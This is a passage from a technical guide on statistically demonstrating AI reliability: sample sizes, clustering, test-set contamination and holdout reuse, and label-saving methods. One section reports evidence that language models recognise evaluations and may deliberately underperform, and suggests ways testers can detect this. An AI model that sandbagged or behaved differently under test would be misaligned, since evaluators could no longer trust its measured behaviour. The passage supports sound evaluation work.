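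Wald's rule sets the thresholds from the buyer's and developer's risks. If these are 5% and 10%, the rule is to accept at 0.05/0.90 (about 0.056) and reject at 0.95/0.10 (9.5). The detector then passes after 71 tests without a miss, 111 with one miss or 151 with two. It fails if a second miss occurs within the first 25 tests or a third within the first 65.

This rule passes about 94% of detectors with a 1% miss rate and about 5% of those with a 5% miss rate, much like the fixed plan that allows three misses in 153 tests. At the 1% rate, it takes about 105 tests on average, against about 150 for the fixed plan. At the 5% rate, it takes about 63, against 79 for the fixed plan if the tester stops at the fourth miss. The saving largely disappears for a detector between the two rates, because its score can stay between the thresholds for a long time. With three well-spaced misses, the sequential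 test runs to 191 tests. *Reliability Demonstration Plans* makes the same point about military equipment, and it also caps the length of the test and adjusts the thresholds slightly to allow for the cap.

Sequential testing is most useful when each result arrives quickly and costs a lot. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies it to AI agents, which may behave differently each time they run. With a fixed plan, detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 a run, checking 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 after every change to the agent. Bhardwaj reports that Wald's test cut the number of runs by 78% in experiments with five models, but elsewhere in the paper puts the usual saving at about half. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for the drone, because the saving depends on how far the true failure rates are from the thresholds.

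Checking results one at a time is less convenient for drone flights than for agent runs, because one flight may film twenty vehicles and the labels may arrive a week later. A group sequential test suits drone flights better, because the tester looks at the results only at a few planned points. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adapts both group sequential tests and Wald's test to model evaluation. A tester who cannot plan in advance when to look can use an "anytime-valid" limit, which holds no matter when the testing stops. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses one for ordinary software and notes that it is somewhat wider than a limit for a fixed number of tests.

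The stated risk also applies only to a single attempt. If a developer submits a slightly altered detector after each failure, and every version has a 5% miss rate, the developer has about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts, even if each attempt uses 59 new tests. Buyers can limit this risk by charging for retests or requiring more tests after each failure.

### Several requirements at once

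Most systems must meet more than one requirement. The drone's buyer might limit misses, badly placed boxes, late detections and seven other kinds of failure to 5% each. If the detector passes only when it meets all ten requirements, the buyer can test each at 95% confidence without correcting for multiple tests. A detector that should be rejected exceeds at least one limit, and the test for that limit will reject it at least 95% of the time. The other nine tests can only make rejection more likely. If the tester can check all ten requirements on every image, the same 59 images are enough.

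The buyer needs more tests if ten confidence limits must all be correct at once. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which proposes letting software process a document automatically only if it meets a separate error limit at every "gate", distinguishes such simultaneous limits from individual ones. The Bonferroni correction is a simple way to get simultaneous limits by dividing the permitted risk among them. With ten limits and a total risk of 5%, each gets 0.5%, so each needs 99.5% confidence and the number of tests rises from 59 to 104.

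The correction matters when the buyer will act on some of the results and ignore others. Suppose the ten requirements are limits on the miss rate in ten conditions, such as snow, dusk and dense forest, and the buyer will fly the drone in whichever conditions its detector passes. A detector with a 5% miss rate in all ten has a 39% chance of passing the 59-test plan in at least one condition by luck. With 104 tests in each condition, that chance falls below 5%.

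GS and colleagues applied this correction when they mapped the conditions in which a policy is reliable enough to use. They tested each policy under nine combinations of sensor noise and actuator noise. In one simulated task, a policy failed 4.64% of its runs under one combination, below their 5% limit. The corrected upper bound on its failure rate was 5.14%, so they rejected the policy for that combination. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed.

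Even without the correction, testing a separate 5% claim for each of ten conditions takes 590 tests. The developer's risk also grows with the number of conditions. A detector that misses 1% of vehicles in every condition has a 0.3% chance of passing all 590 tests. Allowing up to four misses in each condition raises its chance of passing to 69%, but takes 1,810 tests.

A buyer can limit the number of tests by making separate claims only where a high failure rate would change how the drone is used. If the crew would fly the same way at dusk as in daylight, one claim covering both may be enough. Bonferroni's correction raises the number of tests by a smaller factor than testing each claim separately does. In the calculations by Priye and colleagues, going from one certificate to fifty raises the number of examples per certificate from 179 to 450, and the total from 179 to 22,500.

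### Measuring the failure rate

So far the tester has only needed to decide whether the detector is good enough. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems calls this the primary purpose of a demonstration test and calls an estimate of the true reliability a by-product. Sometimes the buyer needs that estimate, for example to work out how many drones to send so that at least one finds the target.

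The number of tests then depends on the precision required. If a system gets a share *p* of its answers right, the share observed in *n* tests has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of it. For a half-width of *d*, the tester needs

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

Measuring an accuracy near 90% to within 3 percentage points takes 385 labelled tests. Measuring it to within 1 point takes 3,458, because tripling the precision takes nine times as many tests. The tester has to guess the accuracy, *p*, beforehand. The cautious guess is 50%, which gives 1,068 tests for a measurement to within 3 points.

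A tester can also use the interval to accept or reject a system, but may overlook the developer's risk. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes choosing a half-width *d* and accepting an AI system if its observed failure rate is below the limit by more than *d*. With a 5% limit, an expected miss rate of 2.5% and a half-width of 2.5 percentage points, the method gives 154 tests, and the detector passes if it misses no more than three vehicles. This plan is almost identical to the earlier one, which allowed three misses in 153 tests, and it protects the buyer just as well. But a detector with the expected 2.5% miss rate passes only 46% of the time.

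### Intervals for small samples

The standard-error formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation can be badly wrong when there are few tests or the failure rate is near zero. After 59 tests without a miss, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as though the detector could never miss. After one miss in 59 tests, the approximate one-sided 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 4.5%, while the exact limit is 7.8%. A tester who required the approximate limit to be below 5% would accept any detector with at most one miss in 59 tests, and would therefore pass 20% of detectors with a true miss rate of 5%.

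Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that evaluators of language models often make this mistake. Benchmarks used to contain thousands of questions, but newer ones often have tens or hundreds because experts have to write and check them. They cite a set of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to annotate, about $4,000 each.

To measure the error, Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations, each with 3 to 100 questions, of models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%. They drew the true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%, so the shortfall for a system that is right 99% of the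 time could be considerably larger than their average.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a better approximation from 1927, or a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all accuracies are equally likely. They consider Clopper-Pearson too cautious because it usually contains the true value more often than its stated confidence level. Their advice is good for estimating a model's accuracy, but the caution is worth keeping for an acceptance test with a fixed limit. A one-sided Wilson limit falls below 5% after only 52 tests without a miss, but a detector with a 5% miss rate passes all 52 tests 6.9% of the time. The Bayesian version needs 58 tests, since its starting assumption counts for about as much as one successful test. A tester with real evidence about the detector could start from a stronger assumption and run fewer tests.

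### Fixed benchmarks and wider claims

Another weakness of benchmark statistics is that two models can differ clearly on a benchmark when there is no good evidence that they differ on similar questions elsewhere. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the estimate depends on which questions the benchmark happens to include.

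The publication recommends a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty, and treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. It tests the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's own summary, the method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it requires extra assumptions that evaluators can partly check. It also separates variation between questions from variation in a model's answers to the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on both a set of table puzzles and a set of logic problems, but they answered each table question more consistently.

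Much of this gain depends on having many results to learn from. A tester with one detector and 59 successes can't estimate which images were difficult, so the method would help little with the drone. The buyer still needs a claim about generalized accuracy, because they want to know how the drone will perform on vehicles it has yet to encounter. Asking a language model the same question several times shows how consistent it is on that question, but a detector normally draws the same boxes each time it is given the same image, so running the 59 images through it twice still counts as only 59 tests.

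## Drawing tests that are independent and representative

The drone's buyer needs 59 independent tests. A folder of 3,000 labelled images may provide no more evidence than that if the images are frames from 30 video clips. The images may also show the wrong conditions, or the developer may already have used them. The formulas in the last section don't account for these faults, so a tester has to check for each one.

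### Counting correlated tests

Suppose a tester films 30 clips, each showing one vehicle, and labels 100 frames from each clip. Frames from the same clip share the same vehicle, background and lighting, so a detector that misses the vehicle in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. It is 0 if misses in the same clip are unrelated, and 1 if the detector either finds the vehicle in every frame of a clip or misses it in every frame.

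With *m* frames in each clip, clustering multiplies the variance of the measured miss rate by the **design effect**, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the **effective sample size**, the number of independent frames that would carry as much information. If *m* is 100 and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, and the 3,000 frames carry as much information as 3,000 / 50.5, or about 59, independent frames.

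Lengthening the clips to 200 frames each would still leave the effective sample size below 60, whereas adding another 30 clips of 100 frames would double it to 119. Labelling one frame from each of 59 separate clips would have given the same effective sample size as the original clips with a fiftieth of the labelling. Weaker correlation also reduces the effective sample size. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that clusters of 25 prompts with a correlation of only 0.1 reduce a benchmark to 29% of its apparent size.

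Kaur warns that the design effect corrects a variance, so putting the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula is only approximate. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model instead, which lets the failure rate vary from cluster to cluster. The result then depends on how the rate varies. Under this model, a detector that misses the vehicle in 5% of frames, with ρ at 0.5, has a 0.04% chance of getting through all 3,000 frames without a miss. If the detector instead makes no mistakes in about 90% of clips and misses about half the frames in the rest, the chance is 5%. This second pattern is the worst case for the buyer at that correlation, and it agrees with the result from an effective sample size of 59, so a tester who doesn't know the pattern should use 59.

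The spread of misses across clips shows whether clustering is a problem. If 3,000 independent frames from 30 clips contained 150 misses, each clip would have about five, and very few would have more than 12. Three clips with 50 misses each would be clear evidence of correlation. A test without a miss can't show whether frames are correlated, so the tester must take ρ from earlier trials or assume a cautious value. The most cautious value, ρ = 1, counts each clip as one test, so 30 clips without a miss support a limit of only 9.5%.

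The clips must also be independent. Thirty clips from one snowy morning at one airfield share the weather, the ground and perhaps the same few lorries. The tester should list what the tests have in common and treat the largest shared unit, such as the day or the site, as the cluster.

### Clustered standard errors

Many language-model benchmarks have the same problem because they ask several questions about one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of clustering from the results:

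SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)]

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of questions, *s*ᵢ is the score on question *i* and *s̄* is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. A pair increases the error if the model scores above average on both questions or below average on both.

Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic models of the time. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The square of that ratio is the design effect, and dividing the number of questions by it shows that they were equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, so the 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 710 independent ones.

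Some evaluators now do this routinely. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered errors for repeated answers to the same question. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one cluster, which reduces 195 prompts in one test set to 75 clusters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method, the cluster bootstrap, for data that include several texts by the same person. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples people, keeping each person's texts together, and measures how much the result varies.

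These methods need many clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters, and the drone's tester has only 30 clips. If a test has no misses, the clustered standard error is zero, like the ordinary one, so it can't support a zero-failure claim.

### Running the same prompt again

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so an evaluator can run each prompt several times, reword it or write new ones. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) gives a formula that separates the three. With *n* underlying questions, *k* wordings of each and *r* runs of each wording, the variance of the average score is

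σ_U²/*n* + σ_P²/(*nk*) + σ_E²/(*nkr*),

where the three σ² terms are the variation between questions, between wordings and between runs. More runs reduce only the last term and more wordings reduce the last two, but new questions reduce all three.

Miller considers a case where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Running every question four times halves the variance, so 100 questions with four answers each are as precise as 200 questions with one answer each. Unlimited runs would only match the precision of 300. The gain is smaller when a model answers consistently. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), two runs of one model had a correlation of 0.87 and provided as much information as 1.07 independent runs. An evaluator can check how consistently a model answers by running a small sample of prompts twice.

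Repeated runs can also make it unclear what an evaluator has counted. Kaur describes how Anthropic tested Claude 2, a 2023 model, by sampling five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 responses in all. Anthropic's report gives four harmful cases, but it counts prompts, so readers can't work out how often a single response, which is what a user receives, was harmful. Kaur also points out that a red-teamer who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred.

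### Building the operational profile

Independent tests support a claim about the drone's use only if the tester draws them from the operational profile. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes a way to build such a profile. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. The paper's main example is a train that must detect obstacles on the track.

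The tester first lists every attribute of the domain that could matter and divides each into classes. For the drone, the attributes might include vehicle type, season, time of day, ground cover and altitude. A white van on snow at dusk in winter, seen from about 100 metres, is one combination of classes. Five attributes with six classes each give 7,776 combinations, too many for a person to assign each one a probability. In the paper's method, the tester supplies only the overall share of each class and rules for how the attributes depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

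The rules for combining conditions can matter as much as the share of each condition. Suppose 20% of the vehicles appear at dusk and 10% in snow. If dusk and snow were unrelated, 2% of the vehicles would appear in snow at dusk. But winter days are short, so perhaps 40% of the vehicles in snow appear at dusk, which is 4% of all vehicles. If the detector misses half of those, they add two percentage points to its overall miss rate instead of one.

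The tester then draws 59 combinations at random according to their probabilities, picks exact values within each class, and films or simulates the scenes. A rare condition, found in 1% of vehicles, has a 55% chance of being absent from all 59 tests. If it is absent, the overall claim still holds, but the buyer learns nothing about that condition.

The paper advises dividing a class further until the system is about equally likely to fail on anything in it. According to the paper, nobody can do this systematically for a realistic domain, so it recommends dividing classes in as much detail as is practical.

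### The effect of a wrong profile

The paper illustrates the danger of unrepresentative tests with a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while another who reverses the numbers measures 86%. With Germany's ratio of cats to dogs, the true accuracy is 90.7%. If the developer had promised 90%, the second tester would have wrongly rejected the system.

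A wrong profile can also make a bad detector more likely to pass. The detector in the first section missed 2% of vehicles on clear days but 6.8% overall in the snowier of the two places. Its chance of passing the 59-test plan is 1.6% if the tests match that place, 6.2% if they match the milder place, and 30% if they all take place on clear days. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) explain in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* that a larger sample makes an estimate more stable but doesn't correct the bias of an unrepresentative sample.

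A tester who can say how wrong the profile might be can still make a weaker claim. If the profile puts at most 10% of the vehicles in the wrong conditions, the true miss rate is at most ten percentage points above the rate under the profile, so a 5% limit becomes 15%. The worst case occurs when the detector finds every vehicle in the conditions that the profile overstates and none in those it understates.

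A rough profile is much better than none. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, tested a network that labels features of pedestrians and whose developer reported an accuracy of about 95.5%. Test sets that weighted every class equally gave clearly different figures. Matching the share of each class brought the result much closer to the developer's figure, even when the researchers estimated the shares from web statistics and their own experience. Adding dependencies between classes brought it closer still. But all the test images came from the training dataset, so the experiment does not show whether the results match performance in the street.

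Testers can sometimes reuse old results by reweighting them. Suppose an archive has 60 tests, 20 each from clear days, dusk and snow, and the profile shares are 70%, 20% and 10%. The tester weights each group by its profile share, so the 20 clear-day tests get 70% of the weight. By the weighting formula in *Measuring GEO Visibility*, the archive is then equivalent to about 37 tests. Even 37 is too high for a zero-failure claim, because a detector that misses 7.2% of vehicles on clear days and none elsewhere exceeds the 5% limit but still passes all 60 tests 22% of the time.

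The tester can check a profile by recording the conditions on real flights and comparing their shares with those in the test. A wrong share matters most where the failure rate differs sharply between conditions. Text needs a different measure. Kaur used a language model's numerical representations of text to compare two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another over three times as much as they resembled the queries. The benchmarks may still represent deliberate attacks well, since the queries came from ordinary use.

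### Keeping a test set from the developer

The Department of Defense's AI manual, DoD Manual 5000.101, distinguishes four kinds of dataset.

| Dataset | Use under the manual | Could it supply the 59 tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model on it | No, the model has learned from it |
| Validation | Assesses learning and helps tune the model's settings | No, it helped to shape the model |
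| Test | Assesses the trained model; developers and testers share it | No, the developers can tune the model to it |
| Independent test | Shares no instance with the other three, and testers withhold it from developers | Yes, if the tester draws it from the profile |

Withholding the last set matters because anyone who knows a finite test can build a system that passes it. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) proves that for any finite test, some model answers every question in it correctly and every other question wrongly.

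The manual's wording allows a developer to train on one frame of a clip while the tester uses the next, because the two frames are different instances. To prevent this, the tester should assign each whole flight, and preferably each whole site, to a single dataset. Under the manual, the independent set should also be operationally representative and contain new kinds of example that test the model's robustness. If the tester includes these examples more often than the drone would meet them, the share of failures no longer estimates the failure probability. The tester can avoid this by reporting results on the added examples separately.

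### Test data in the training set

Contamination occurs when test inputs, or near copies of them, enter the training data. Suppose 12 of the drone's 59 test images had been in the training data and the detector had memorised them. Only 47 valid tests would remain, and a detector with a 5% miss rate would pass 9% of the time instead of just under 5%.

Training a model on all of its test data can make its score meaningless. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately trained networks this way in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. Every network scored 100% on a small artificial benchmark where the best normally scored about 65%.

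A tester who has the training data can search it for duplicates of the test inputs, including cropped or resized images and other frames from the same clips. A tester with black-box access can collect fresh inputs and see whether the score falls. The score may also fall because the new inputs are harder, so a fall does not prove contamination. Fregonara and colleagues cite earlier work in which new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks lowered accuracy by 3 to 15%, mostly because the images differed. The conditions of the fresh tests should therefore match those of the old ones as closely as possible.

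### Choosing models on the same test set

A test set can lose its independence even if no image from it enters the training data. A developer who tries 30 versions of the detector on the same 59 images and submits the best may pass by luck. The risk is smaller if the versions tend to miss the same vehicles.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that reusing test data can make a classifier seem more accurate than it is. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 "holdout" examples for testing, all with random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. From 10,000 random features, they kept those that appeared to predict the label in both sets. They then combined the 500 that looked strongest in training into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the holdout set.

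Their remedy, Thresholdout, keeps the developer from accessing the holdout set directly. When the developer requests a score, Thresholdout compares the training score with the holdout score. If they are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with random noise added. It can return only a fixed number of these noisy scores before the developer needs a new holdout set.

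The number of holdout examples this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but roughly with the square root of the budget. By the formula in Dwork and colleagues' proof, answering 100 questions to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 5.5 million examples, even if the developer never overfits. If the 100 questions were fixed in advance, it would take about 1,700. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

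A buyer who reveals only "pass" or "fail" needs far fewer tests. Dwork and colleagues also show that short answers limit how much a developer can learn. If testing stops at the first pass, every earlier answer was "fail", so the buyer can apply the Bonferroni correction to the permitted attempts. The buyer then needs 104 tests to allow ten attempts on the same images, and 149 to allow a hundred. This works only if the buyer never says which vehicles the detector missed.

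Ordinary reuse of a test set may do less damage than the theory allows. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models and compared choosing the best of 30 configurations by validation score with choosing it by test score. Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on a large image benchmark and by up to 2.8 points on a small language one. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so researchers who want to know which model is better can worry less about reuse, but 2.8 points is more than half of the drone's 5% limit. The configurations were random, and a developer who learned from each result might raise the reported accuracy more.

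Detailed feedback makes reusing a test riskier. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) describes attacks on four language-model benchmarks, using thousands of submissions and no access to the questions. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. The figure was 95% when the leaderboard revealed results for each task. The paper leaves open how often normal development causes such errors. A drone buyer who reports separate miss rates for snow, dusk and forest after every attempt gives the developer more to tune to than one who reports a single verdict.

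Testers can detect reuse by logging every run of a model on the test set and by keeping a second set sealed. Fregonara and colleagues made a similar check with 2,000 fresh images for the large image benchmark. They found that the advantage of choosing models by their test-set scores was too small to distinguish from noise.

### Systems that behave differently under test

Some language models can tell when someone is evaluating them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from evaluations and real use. Given one item from an evaluation and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, would have rated the evaluation item as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

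Kaur cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, though recognising a test does not prove that a model changes its behaviour. If a model recognises the test and follows one strategy throughout, its answers are no longer independent evidence about how it behaves in use. Testers may then learn little more than that strategy from a thousand prompts, and adding another thousand won't help.

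An evaluator can look for this by running the same tasks with and without features that suggest a test, such as artificial names or unusually neat instructions. Mixing test prompts into ordinary traffic, or checking a random sample of real use, gives a more direct comparison.

A drone's developer may know which range will be used for testing and could tune the vehicle detector to the runway and the few vehicles there, even though the detector itself does not recognize that it is being tested. Volkswagen similarly designed diesel engines to run differently during emissions tests, and Buchsbaum and colleagues cite reports that Fiat's emission controls switched off after 22 minutes, when the German test lasted 20. The tester can check for such tuning by moving some flights to a site the developer has never seen and comparing the miss rates.

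## Using the model's outputs to reduce labelling

Suppose the drone has filmed 10,000 scenes that match the operational profile, each with one vehicle. The detector usually draws several boxes in a scene, some around rocks or sheds, so a person has to find the vehicle and check whether one of the boxes is on it. Running the detector on all 10,000 scenes takes little time, but labelling them would take weeks. Even with black-box access, a tester can use the detector's outputs, or those of another model, to choose which scenes to label and how to combine the results. Methods that get the same precision from fewer labelled tests are forms of **variance reduction**. They can save a lot of labelling when the tester wants to measure the miss rate, but they help much less with a zero-failure claim.

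### Sampling by group

Detectors normally give each box a confidence score. Suppose the tester calls a scene "confident" if its best box scores highly and "unsure" otherwise. The detector misses 1% of vehicles in the confident scenes, which make up 80% of the total, and 21% in the unsure scenes, so it misses 5% overall.

The law of total variance splits the variation in the results into two parts. If *Y* is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and *G* is the group, then

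Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *G*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *G*]).

The first term is the average variance within the groups, and the second is the variance between the groups' miss rates. For the detector, the total variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The variance within the groups is 0.8 × 0.0099 + 0.2 × 0.1659 = 0.0411, and the remaining 0.0064 is the variance between the groups.

A simple random sample is subject to both parts of the variance, because it may contain too many unsure scenes. Stratified sampling avoids this by fixing the number of labels in each group and weighting each group's miss rate by its known share. If the tester labels the groups in proportion to their size, only the variance within the groups remains. Measuring the miss rate to within 2 percentage points then takes 395 labels instead of 457.

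The tester can reduce the number of labels further by labelling a larger share of the scenes in the group whose results vary most. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the best number of labels for group *h* is proportional to *N*ₕσₕ, where *N*ₕ is the group's size and σₕ is the standard deviation of its results. The confident scenes make up 80% of the total and have a standard deviation of about 0.10, while the unsure ones make up 20% and have a standard deviation of about 0.41. The two products are almost equal, so the tester should label about as many unsure scenes as confident ones, which takes only 250 labels.

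The tester has to guess the standard deviations before labelling. A bad guess does not bias the estimate, because the weights still reflect each group's true share, but it can waste labels. If the confidence scores were meaningless and the detector missed 5% in both groups, splitting the labels equally between the groups would give a variance 36% higher than that of simple random sampling.

### Correcting a cheap predictor

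The tester may also have a second model that can predict which vehicles the detector missed. For example, a detector too large to run on the drone could process the footage on the ground and flag a scene when it finds a vehicle where the drone's detector drew no box.

Counting these flags as misses would be risky. In *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, Guerriero tried two automatic substitutes for human labels on a network that reads handwritten digits. The network was right about 96% of the time. A set of rules estimated its reliability at about 92%, and a majority vote of three networks estimated it at 98.5%. The vote therefore underestimated the failure rate, giving 1.5% instead of about 4%, probably because the three networks shared some mistakes.

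Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of labels to correct such errors. Suppose the large detector flags 875 of the 10,000 scenes, or 8.75%. People then label another 400 scenes from the same profile and find 18 misses, or 4.5%. The large detector flags 32 of the same 400 scenes, or 8%, so it overstates the miss rate by 3.5 percentage points. Subtracting that difference from 8.75% gives a corrected estimate of 5.25%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, calls the correction a "rectifier".

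The correction removes the predictor's bias, but a poor predictor can still make the estimate less precise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a weight, λ, that controls how much the predictions count:

estimate = *Ȳ* + λ(*f̄*ᵤ − *f̄*ₗ).

Here *Ȳ* is the miss rate in the labelled scenes, and *f̄*ᵤ and *f̄*ₗ are the shares that the predictor flags in the unlabelled and labelled scenes. Setting λ to 1 gives the calculation above, and setting it to 0 ignores the predictor. With many unlabelled scenes and *n* labelled ones, the variance of the estimate is about

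[Var(*Y*) − 2λCov(*Y*, *f*) + λ²Var(*f*)] / *n*.

The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(*Y*, *f*) / Var(*f*), where it equals Var(*Y*)(1 − ρ²) / *n* and ρ is the correlation between the predictions and the true results. The number of labels needed is therefore multiplied by about 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.7, a 3-point margin needs about 196 labelled tests instead of 385.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, also give a formula for when unlabelled inputs are limited. With only 1,000 of them, the same predictor would lower the number of tests from 385 to about 232. They note that 1 − ρ² is also a theoretical limit, so in large samples no other way of combining the same predictions with the labels can reduce the number of tests further.

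A predictor that seems accurate may have a low correlation with rare failures. Suppose the large detector flags 80% of the drone detector's misses and wrongly flags 5% of the scenes where the drone's detector found the vehicle. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, the saving depends on how often the drone's detector misses.

| True miss rate | Correlation, ρ | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 58% |
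| 5% | 0.58 | 33% |
| 1% | 0.32 | 10% |

When misses are rare, most flags are false alarms. At a 5% miss rate, giving the predictions full weight would increase the variance by 18%, whereas the best weight, about 0.45, reduces it by a third. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 2% would increase that reduction to 52%, so a low false-alarm rate is especially important in a predictor for a good detector.

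Prediction-powered inference is closely related to control variates, an older way of improving an estimate by using a correlated quantity whose average is known. Early attempts to evaluate machine-written text with control variates saved little labelling. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), automatic scores reduced the human judgements needed for summaries by only about 6% to 14%, because the scores correlated weakly with those judgements. Language models are now better at judging text, and *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) uses their preferences as the control variate. The fraction of human labels saved is again ρ². The same formula applies when the control variate is a simulation of each test.

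### Active testing

Active testing can give each scene its own chance of selection, while stratified sampling gives every scene in a group the same chance. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) use a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the right answer for each unlabelled input. They then select inputs with a probability proportional to the tested model's expected loss, so inputs it is likely to get wrong are chosen more often.

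A plain average of the results would overstate the failure rate, so each result needs an importance weight. If the tester selects a scene from a pool of *N* with probability *q*, its weight is roughly 1/(*Nq*). A scene with five times the average chance of selection therefore counts for a fifth as much. The exact weight for the *m*th of *M* labels is

*v*ₘ = 1 + [(*N* − *M*) / (*N* − *m*)] × [1 / ((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1].

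The formula accounts for the tester labelling each scene only once. If the tester labels the whole pool, then *M* equals *N*, every weight is 1, and the estimate is the ordinary average.

With a perfect surrogate, one label would be enough to estimate the miss rate, although a tester who had one would already know the rate and would not need to test. Suppose the detector misses 500 of the 10,000 vehicles and the tester selects only from those 500. Each has a 1/500 chance of being selected, so the first result has a weight of 500/10,000, and that single miss gives an estimate of exactly 5%.

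Kossen and colleagues found that active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two of their image datasets and about half as many on a harder one. The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. When they selected images by the uncertainty of a network trained on only 250 images, the estimate was worse than with random sampling, probably because the network's uncertainty estimates were poor. The best surrogate in that experiment was a random forest, a simpler model that makes different mistakes.

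Earlier work on active testing used image classifiers that were tiny by current standards. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation enough to use the method on language models, by putting a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt instead of retraining it. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model with 70 billion. On four text-classification datasets, the squared error of the estimate was typically 32% lower than with random sampling.

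Active testing failed in one of Berrada and colleagues' cases because the dataset contained wrong labels. They examined the 45 sentences whose labels differed most strongly from the large model's predictions, and found that 75% of those labels were wrong. Such errors do more damage under active testing than under random sampling. The tester rarely selects a sentence that the surrogate predicts the model will get right, so a wrong label on one that is selected gets a large weight. For the drone, a second person should check any miss in a scene where the surrogate predicted a low chance of error.

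The tester also needs to know how far to trust an estimate from a single run. Berrada and colleagues compute an error estimate by resampling the weighted results, but concede that it has no theoretical guarantee. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time according to their introduction, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels according to their results. The error estimate is useful for checking progress, but a buyer who needs 95% confidence should not rely on it.

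Importance weights cause more trouble when a model writes out its answer instead of choosing from a list. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that a direct extension of Berrada and colleagues' method did no better than random sampling. If the surrogate is sure of an answer and the target model is not, the question is rarely selected but can dominate the estimate when it is.

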